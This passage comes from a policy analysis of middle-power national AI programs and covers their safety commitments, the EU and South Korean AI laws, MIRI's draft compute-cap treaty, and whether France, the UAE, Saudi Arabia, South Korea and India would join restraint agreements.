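The developers that now lead several national programs are missing from the list. SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage, the three teams left in South Korea's contest, did not sign in Seoul or join later. Neither did Motif, Sarvam, BharatGen or Humain. MiniMax, which built humain-m3 for Saudi Arabia, joined but had published no framework by December 2025.

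Several of these developers were barely building models in May 2024, so their absence from the Seoul signatories is little evidence of their attitudes. It does show a weakness in promises by named companies, because a government can move its support within months to another developer that isn't bound by the earlier company's promise. South Korea dropped Naver from its contest in January 2026, which left no Seoul signatory among its national teams.

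Sarvam and BharatGen joined voluntary commitments at the Delhi summit in February 2026. The commitments concern sharing statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, and they include no thresholds.

### What governments signed

Governments have issued a joint statement at each of the four main AI summits, and in Seoul they issued two. None of these statements is legally binding.

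| State | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Signed | – | Signed | Not on the list |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| India | Signed | – | Signed | Signed |

The leaders' session in Seoul was small, so the dashes in the table do not indicate refusals. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that ten countries and the EU backed the session's statements on shared policies, exchanging information on safety tests, and a network of AI safety institutes.

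At Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies.

The Seoul ministers went furthest. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. All five states in the table joined, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not. The ministers meant to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. A shared threshold would have been a useful first step towards an agreement, since states have to define a threshold before they can limit the models above it.

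The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. It called for AI that is open, inclusive and safe, and dealt largely with access, jobs and energy use. China signed it, but the United States and Britain declined. The United States objected mainly to excessive regulation, while Britain said the statement did too little on global governance and national security. The Delhi declaration of February 2026 put still more weight on spreading the benefits of AI. More than eighty governments endorsed it, including the United States, China and apparently all five states in the table.

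South Korea co-hosted the second summit, France hosted the third and India the fourth, so these states had considerable influence over the summits' change of subject. They may have preferred the new subject because their programs are meant to help them catch up, and a government trying to catch up gains more from a declaration about sharing technology than from one about limiting it. Still, the same five governments agreed in Seoul that severe-risk thresholds were worth finding, and none seems to have formally withdrawn from that position.

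### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the strictest law that applies to any of these developers. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 (ALLAI, *GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025), and the European Commission's power to fine developers was due to begin a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the law, mainly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose changing these two dates. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

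The EU AI Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, including as downloads. A developer must normally prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The first two duties do not apply to a model under a genuinely open-source licence. K2 Horizon, A.X K2 and Apertus are all licensed under Apache 2.0 and were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so their developers qualify for this exemption.

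Mistral Large 4 probably does not qualify, even if its training compute was below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Mistral requires one from companies that sell hosted access.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models with systemic risk lose the exemption. Once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Large 4 may well be above this threshold, but Mistral is not known to have said whether it notified the Commission.

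#### What Mistral accepted by signing the code

Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice, whose final version appeared in July 2025. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the law. Mistral signed it, despite Mensch's request for a pause in the law. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Aleph Alpha as another European signatory and Meta as the most notable company to refuse.

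The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It turns much of the Seoul promise into something a regulator can examine. One measure, quoted by METR, requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework that the public has not seen. That would be better than having no framework, but it would not meet the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

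The code allows for open release. Its duty to secure a model's weights ends once the developer publishes them, and does not apply to a model weaker than one already available for download. The second exemption follows the marginal-risk argument, and Mistral can rely on it until its own models overtake the best public Chinese model.

Under the AI Act, a developer must therefore assess a powerful model before releasing it, and the Commission can act if the risks are unacceptable. The Act does not ban training or publishing a model merely because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Governments would have to pass another law to set a hard limit at that level, but they would already have a definition, a regulator and a duty on developers to report.

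### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its enforcement decree at that time set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the law's safety duties, ten times the European figure. The duties apply only if a model also uses the most advanced technology and poses a broad risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer must then identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and report to the science ministry.

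No model in the state contest is close to this level. To reach it, SK Telecom would have needed about sixty times the compute it used to pre-train A.X K2. The maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

The planned frontier project could produce a model that passes the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer running 10,000 B200 chips at a third of their top speed would reach it in about five months, and the Vera Rubin chips that the ministry wants to buy are faster. The ministry would then oversee the safety of a model that it had funded, partly owned and promised to the public. A delay on safety grounds would embarrass the ministry, although its shares would make a delay easier to impose.

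The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India do not appear to have a comparable law. In November 2025, India's government published guidelines that rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and it saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. If Sarvam trains its trillion-parameter model, the model could cross the European threshold without Sarvam having any special duties in India.

### Whether a promise has ever stopped a release

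No middle-power developer is known to have withheld a model because of the Seoul commitments, a summit declaration or either of these laws. Mistral's three-week preview of Large 4 does not appear to be an exception, because *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the planned release date on the day the preview opened.

This record is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because nearly all of these models were less capable than ones already public, and even a careful company might have found no reason to withhold them. The better test so far is the promise to publish a framework, which took some staff time but didn't require a company to give up any model. Three of the six middle-power signatories kept that promise, and Naver has since removed the strictest parts of its framework. Governments and companies readily signed voluntary commitments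 that demanded little, but did much less when a commitment required work.

American companies have also not shown that voluntary limits last. Meta did keep the weights of Muse Spark private after the model crossed one of the company's thresholds. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, some because competitors might not do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a pause if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped together under terms that everyone could verify.

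G42 and Humain accepted stricter conditions to buy American chips in 2025. Both agreed to security and reporting requirements supervised by a foreign government. The requirements did not limit what either company could train or publish, but they show that state-backed developers in the Gulf will accept outside supervision when they get something valuable in return and could lose it by cheating.

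## Whether prestige and sovereignty would keep them out of a restraint agreement

G42 and Humain accepted foreign supervision because they wanted American chips. A restraint agreement would require much more of their governments, and people who doubt that one could last often point to the states that might refuse to join. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI concedes in reply that a single incautious project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint.

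The holdout argument, applied to sovereign AI programs, has four premises: middle powers build models for status and independence; an agreement would freeze them in an inferior position; they could still train and release a model that matters; and nobody could impose penalties heavy enough to make them join. If all four hold, the United States and China would gain only a delay by restraining themselves, so they might not do it.

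### Do these states build for status?

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the best-known account of prestige as a motive for building nuclear weapons in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). He gave three reasons a state may want the bomb: it seeks security, politicians and scientists at home gain from the program, or it sees the bomb as something a modern great power owns. France was his main example of the prestige motive.

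Yew and colleagues find a similar motive in AI policy. At the 2025 Paris summit, Macron called technological sovereignty a strategic imperative, and France has worked with the UAE and India towards a "third pole" alongside the United States and China.

But governments can get a lot of status without much independence. Yew and colleagues cite critics who say that "sovereign" products let governments signal independence while still relying on American companies. Humain commissioned its newest Arabic model from a Chinese company. A government satisfied with this arrangement would lose little from a limit on training.

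The wish for independence is a more serious obstacle. *Against Comparative Advantage* defends national models as a fallback that is always available if the United States restricts access, though it ranks access to American models first. A fallback works just as well if its weights are private, so countries that want independence have reason to oppose a low cap on training but little reason to oppose a ban on releasing weights.

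Prestige can also favour restraint. Sagan argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only five nuclear-armed states, changed what the bomb stood for. If Ukraine had kept the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s instead of giving them up, it would have been grouped with North Korea and Iraq rather than France.

Something similar may be starting with AI. In September 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) described an informal alliance of Western leaders who want global limits. The leaders of Norway and Finland proposed a supervisory regime, and Macron's government asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. Macron apparently sees prestige both in having a French model and in leading on controls. He has given up little by calling for limits so far, since no current proposal would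 restrict Mistral.

### Would an agreement freeze them in second place?

MIRI's own draft treaty gives this premise strong support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an executive council initially made up of the United States and China. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Together they could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, though other members could suggest changes and the council could admit new members later.

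The inspection rules are even harder to accept. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The technical body's staff would see all the code and training data. A Chinese official could stop a company in Bengaluru from training a Hindi model, even after the company had opened its data to the body's staff.

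Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for caps that force countries to give something up. The treaty also shows that unequal caps can offend a country's sense of status. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States could have, and resentment of the ratio contributed to Japan's decision to renounce the treaty in 1934.

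The usual reply is that middle powers would be worse off without an agreement, because the leaders would keep pulling away. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would cede America's technological lead, but their draft would cede only part of it. American companies would keep the models they have already trained, and nobody else could train equally capable ones. Unless members got access to those models, the inequality would last as long as the treaty, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

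### Which models MIRI's draft would forbid

The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP. Existing models would remain, so the table shows which training runs developers could not repeat. The compute figures are the same rough estimates as before.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^25 | Banned |
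| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Falcon 180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | Banned |
| K2 Horizon flagship | 2.4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| A.X K2 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Banned |
| ALLaM 70B, built on Llama 2 | 2.5 × 10^23 added | Banned |
| humain-m3, built on MiniMax-M3 | 1.4 × 10^23 added | Banned |
| Sarvam-105B | 7.4 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Prelude 9B | 5.5 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Soofi S | 5.1 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
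| ALLaM 7B, from scratch | 2.2 × 10^23 | Needs approval |

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, France, the UAE, South Korea and Switzerland could not train their leading models again. India and Germany could train theirs again with American and Chinese permission. Saudi Arabia would exceed the lower limit that applies to further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues set that limit because they accept that nobody can recall weights already released, and they want to stop people from building much stronger models on top of them.

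The draft would also end the larger projects now in preparation, including Sarvam's trillion-parameter model and South Korea's $3.5 billion frontier project. The technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology, but either superpower could veto the exemption.

Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold partly because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. For the same reason, they would restrict research into better training methods. That restriction would affect academic programs even if they trained only small models. IFM probably could not publish another technical report as detailed as the one for K2 Horizon.

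### A much higher cap, or a ban on release alone

The compute thresholds in treaty proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

A training cap of 10^27 FLOP would do little to freeze the current hierarchy. Mistral could train a model with more than sixty times the compute of Large 4, and Grok 4's training run used only half the permitted amount. The cap would stop or slow the leaders while leaving the followers years of room to catch up. That is close to the best agreement a middle power could hope for.

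A generous cap would be less attractive to people who fear superintelligence. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years' time would achieve what takes 9 × 10^27 today, which is above even the high estimate for the current frontier. The members would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would constrain the followers just as they approached the limit. A government that joined because the cap was generous might then leave.

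A ban on releasing the weights of strong models would still allow countries to train them. If members set the threshold just above China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the strongest open-weight model, developers could still release every middle-power model in the table.

Middle powers could fairly complain that a ban on open-weight releases favours American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their strongest models private, so they would lose nothing and would no longer have to compete with free models. This would give middle powers a reason to bargain for cheaper access to closed models, but only a weak reason to stay out of the agreement, since China would give up far more than France or South Korea.

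### Could one holdout matter?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think an agreement between only the United States and China would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. The calculations for Mistral and IFM put the time to reach a paused frontier at about one to seven years, depending mostly on how fast their compute grew. The MIRI estimate is therefore plausible if a state pays for the training and keeps getting chips.

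The premise is weaker for other states. India and Saudi Arabia have not completed a training run even as large as K2 Horizon's. How much a holdout matters also depends on the agreement. A ban on superintelligence fails if France secretly trains a dangerous model, even if it never publishes it. A release ban fails only if someone publishes or steals the weights, so a state that refuses to sign but keeps its best model private does little damage.

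### The price of staying out

MIRI proposes to bring in holdouts by rewarding states that join and penalizing those that refuse. Members would share computing clusters for approved uses, and richer ones would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and chip-making equipment, and members would refuse to import their AI services and impose sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, the draft treaty allows sabotage, seizure of chips and narrowly targeted military strikes, even against states that never signed.

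The chip embargo is the most credible part. The supply chain depends on American chip designers, on TSMC, on the Dutch company ASML, which is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and on three makers of specialised memory, two of them Korean. If these companies' home countries and China acted together, any outsider would need many years to build a replacement industry.

Enforcement against a friendly country is much less certain. The United States sanctioned India after its 1998 nuclear tests but had lifted most of the sanctions by 2001. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule against supplying states that refuse full inspections. France is an American ally with its own nuclear weapons, so a threat to strike Mistral's data centre south of Paris would hardly be credible.

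How hard it is to detect secret training depends largely on the height of the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Running at a third of their top speed, about 400 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in three months while drawing less than half a megawatt. Performing 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 400,000 H100s and 400 megawatts. A low cap therefore requires far more intrusive inspections, the part of an agreement that a government concerned with sovereignty is most likely to resist.

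Some middle powers also have leverage. Forethought advises them to exploit America's need for their help against China. But much of that leverage would disappear if Washington and Beijing agreed on restraint, because it depends on their rivalry. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that a country can use a chokepoint such as ASML only if it can withstand American retaliation, which few can.

The United States and China together could almost certainly pressure the UAE, Saudi Arabia and South Korea into joining a restraint agreement, but nobody could easily do the same to France or India.

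### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Washington and Beijing are still far from such an agreement. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

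The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The most specific result was an agreement, described by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

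None of these announcements limits training or the release of weights. They resemble the opening stages that Scher and colleagues imagine, in which the two countries make joint declarations and set up communication channels before negotiating any cap. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A treaty against superintelligence would need a different term or a very careful definition, because the US government now uses "super intelligence" for everything that others call AI. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the word can then no longer mark a level at which stricter checks begin.

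### Middle powers as leaders and enforcers

For now, several middle powers want more restraint than Washington does. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026), and has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. Canada is also paying for domestic AI capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes this approach as combining sovereign capacity with coalitions on particular issues. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) calls for a charter that would include both technological sovereignty and global governance. A government can therefore pursue both a national model and a treaty, at least if its developers are well behind the frontier.

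More ambitious plans would have middle powers enforce restraint without waiting for the superpowers. One proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, and jointly add penalties as an outsider's research became more dangerous. The EU and Japan could roughly meet the economic condition by themselves, but they have only about 7% of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or several other very populous countries.

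A restraint agreement would also need to survive American pressure. Brookings expects that even a milder project, in which middle powers pooled their AI capacity, could lead Washington to threaten chip licences, cloud contracts and security ties. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell members of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group, that they cannot also join "duplicative" initiatives with conflicting expectations. South Korea and the EU belong to the group. The United States could press each member of a coalition separately and offer it a private deal to leave.

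The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests a more modest role, in which middle powers convene talks and draft standards that rivals would not propose to each other. This role is more realistic, and it could get middle powers better terms, because a state that helps draft the rules can argue for neutral inspectors before the superpowers have settled on using their own.

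### What these five states did about nuclear weapons

All five states faced a similar choice over nuclear technology. They responded very differently.

France tested a bomb in 1960 and stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, although the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power. It announced in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed, but in the 1970s it agreed to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants that could extract plutonium. India never signed and has long objected that the treaty divides states into those that may have the bomb and those that may not.

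South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, when it doubted American protection. The United States threatened to withdraw support. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up its plan to buy a French plutonium reprocessing plant the following year.

The UAE renounced uranium enrichment and plutonium extraction in a 2009 agreement that gave it access to American nuclear technology. It also secured the right to seek new terms if the United States offered another country in the region a better deal. Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT but has long resisted renouncing enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

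Dependence on the United States predicts these choices about nuclear weapons better than ambition does. South Korea wanted a nuclear weapon and gave it up, while France and India depended less on the United States and could refuse. India's record with another treaty suggests that it objects to unequal rules. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the same weapons for every member, and destroyed its stockpile under international inspection by 2009.

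The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, mainly because people can copy model weights. France's bomb did not give other countries the bomb, and the NPT has remained useful despite several holdouts. A single release of dangerous weights would give everyone the capability at once, so an AI agreement could tolerate far fewer failures. But a nuclear arsenal protects its owner, whereas publishing a powerful model also arms the owner's enemies. A state that held out for security reasons would therefore want to train a powerful model and keep it private, which would violate a cap on training but not a ban on release.

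Nuclear programs could also become largely self-sufficient, as India's did, while an AI developer that wants to keep up with the frontier needs new foreign chips every few years. Governments ran the weapons programs themselves, whereas a French or Indian promise on AI would have to bind private companies.

### What could bring them in

Chips are the obvious incentive to offer the Gulf states and South Korea. Members could receive a guaranteed supply for running existing models and for permitted training. The guarantee would have to be firmer than a licence that one government can withdraw, or joining would only deepen their dependence.

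Access to frontier models may be worth even more. The United States already bargains with it. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites reports that Bessent told the Japanese government during a visit to Tokyo that selected banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. Chatham House recommends that countries aligned with a superpower put access guarantees in writing, including the conditions for suspending them. After the shutdown of June 2026, a written promise might not be enough. An American company could instead place a copy of its model on guarded servers in Paris or Seoul. The copy would keep running during a dispute, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

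This inducement would be much more valuable during a pause. A guaranteed model is normally outdated within months, but it would stay among the best in the world if nobody were allowed to train a better one. The inducement would also address much of the complaint about a frozen hierarchy, because members would use the same models as the leaders even though they had not built them.

Bello wants Canada and the EU to demand visibility into the strongest unreleased models. Washington could offer this without giving up much, and it would help smaller members judge whether the leaders were complying.

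France and India probably care most about having a say in decisions. They could join the executive council in MIRI's draft, but each new member would have a veto, which would slow decisions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses another draft, by Miotti and Wasil, in which all member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Replacing American and Chinese inspectors with an international staff, like the one that carries out nuclear inspections, would remove India's strongest objection.

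The easiest concession would be to exempt small models. Raising MIRI's limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would legalise new models the size of A.X K2 and K2 Horizon. Raising it to 10^25 would also cover Apertus and possibly Large 4, which is already good enough at cyberattacks to warrant caution. Negotiators could allow the larger models only if developers kept the weights private.

### Five states under three agreements

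The judgements below assume that the United States and China have both joined and are prepared to punish holdouts. The first agreement is MIRI's draft as written. The other two have equal rules and international inspectors, and the release ban applies only to models stronger than any now public. The confidence in each judgement is given in brackets.

| State | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP | Release ban |
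|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Probably joins (medium) | Joins (high) | Joins (high) |
| Saudi Arabia | Probably joins (low) | Joins (medium) | Joins (high) |
| South Korea | Probably joins (low) | Joins (high) | Probably joins (medium) |
| France | Stays out (medium) | Probably joins (medium) | Probably joins (low) |
| India | Stays out (high) | Probably joins (low) | Probably joins (low) |

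The UAE has the most to lose from a chip embargo and has made a similar bargain before. Chatham House says the country traded full technological independence for privileged access to American AI. A low cap would end IFM's work on large models, but the UAE could still fill its data centres with paying customers. Abu Dhabi would probably insist, as it did in 2009, that Saudi Arabia get no better terms.

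Saudi Arabia would give up little under any of the three, since it has no large model of its own to protect. Its record on enrichment is the main reason for low confidence about the strict cap. The crown prince may refuse a permanent limit to preserve future options, or at least hold out for major concessions. Playing Washington against Beijing would not work if both were enforcing the same treaty.

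South Korea would strongly dislike the strict cap, which would ban the winner of its own contest and make the frontier project pointless. But it depends on the United States for defence as well as chips, and in the 1970s it gave up its nuclear weapons programme, which was more important. Its memory manufacturers give it a better bargaining position than it had then, so it might well negotiate a higher cap. A release ban would be easier for it to accept, particularly if the state holds shares in the frontier developer, though SK Telecom and LG might object.

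France would probably refuse a treaty that gave China a veto over Mistral's training runs and France no vote. It might instead promise to follow the rules voluntarily, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. That promise would have some value but would not bind Mistral. A seat on the council could persuade France to join. France's response to the release ban is harder to predict. Macron's support for global controls makes joining more likely, but Mistral has built its business and reputation on open weights, and French governments have lobbied on the company's behalf before.

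India is the country most likely to refuse MIRI's draft agreement, which combines an unequal council with Chinese inspectors in Indian data centres. For several years, India's refusal would do less harm than France's, because India's best models are below the cap. India's acceptance of the chemical weapons treaty is the best reason to expect it to join an agreement with equal rules. It might still see any limit as a way to keep latecomers behind, especially if it had just begun training its first trillion-parameter model.

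The United States staying outside the agreement would change these judgements more than any revision of the thresholds. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and South Korea would have little reason to join a coalition against the wishes of their main supplier. France might help lead one, and India could join if it had an equal vote, but neither could do much to stop American companies from training the strongest models.
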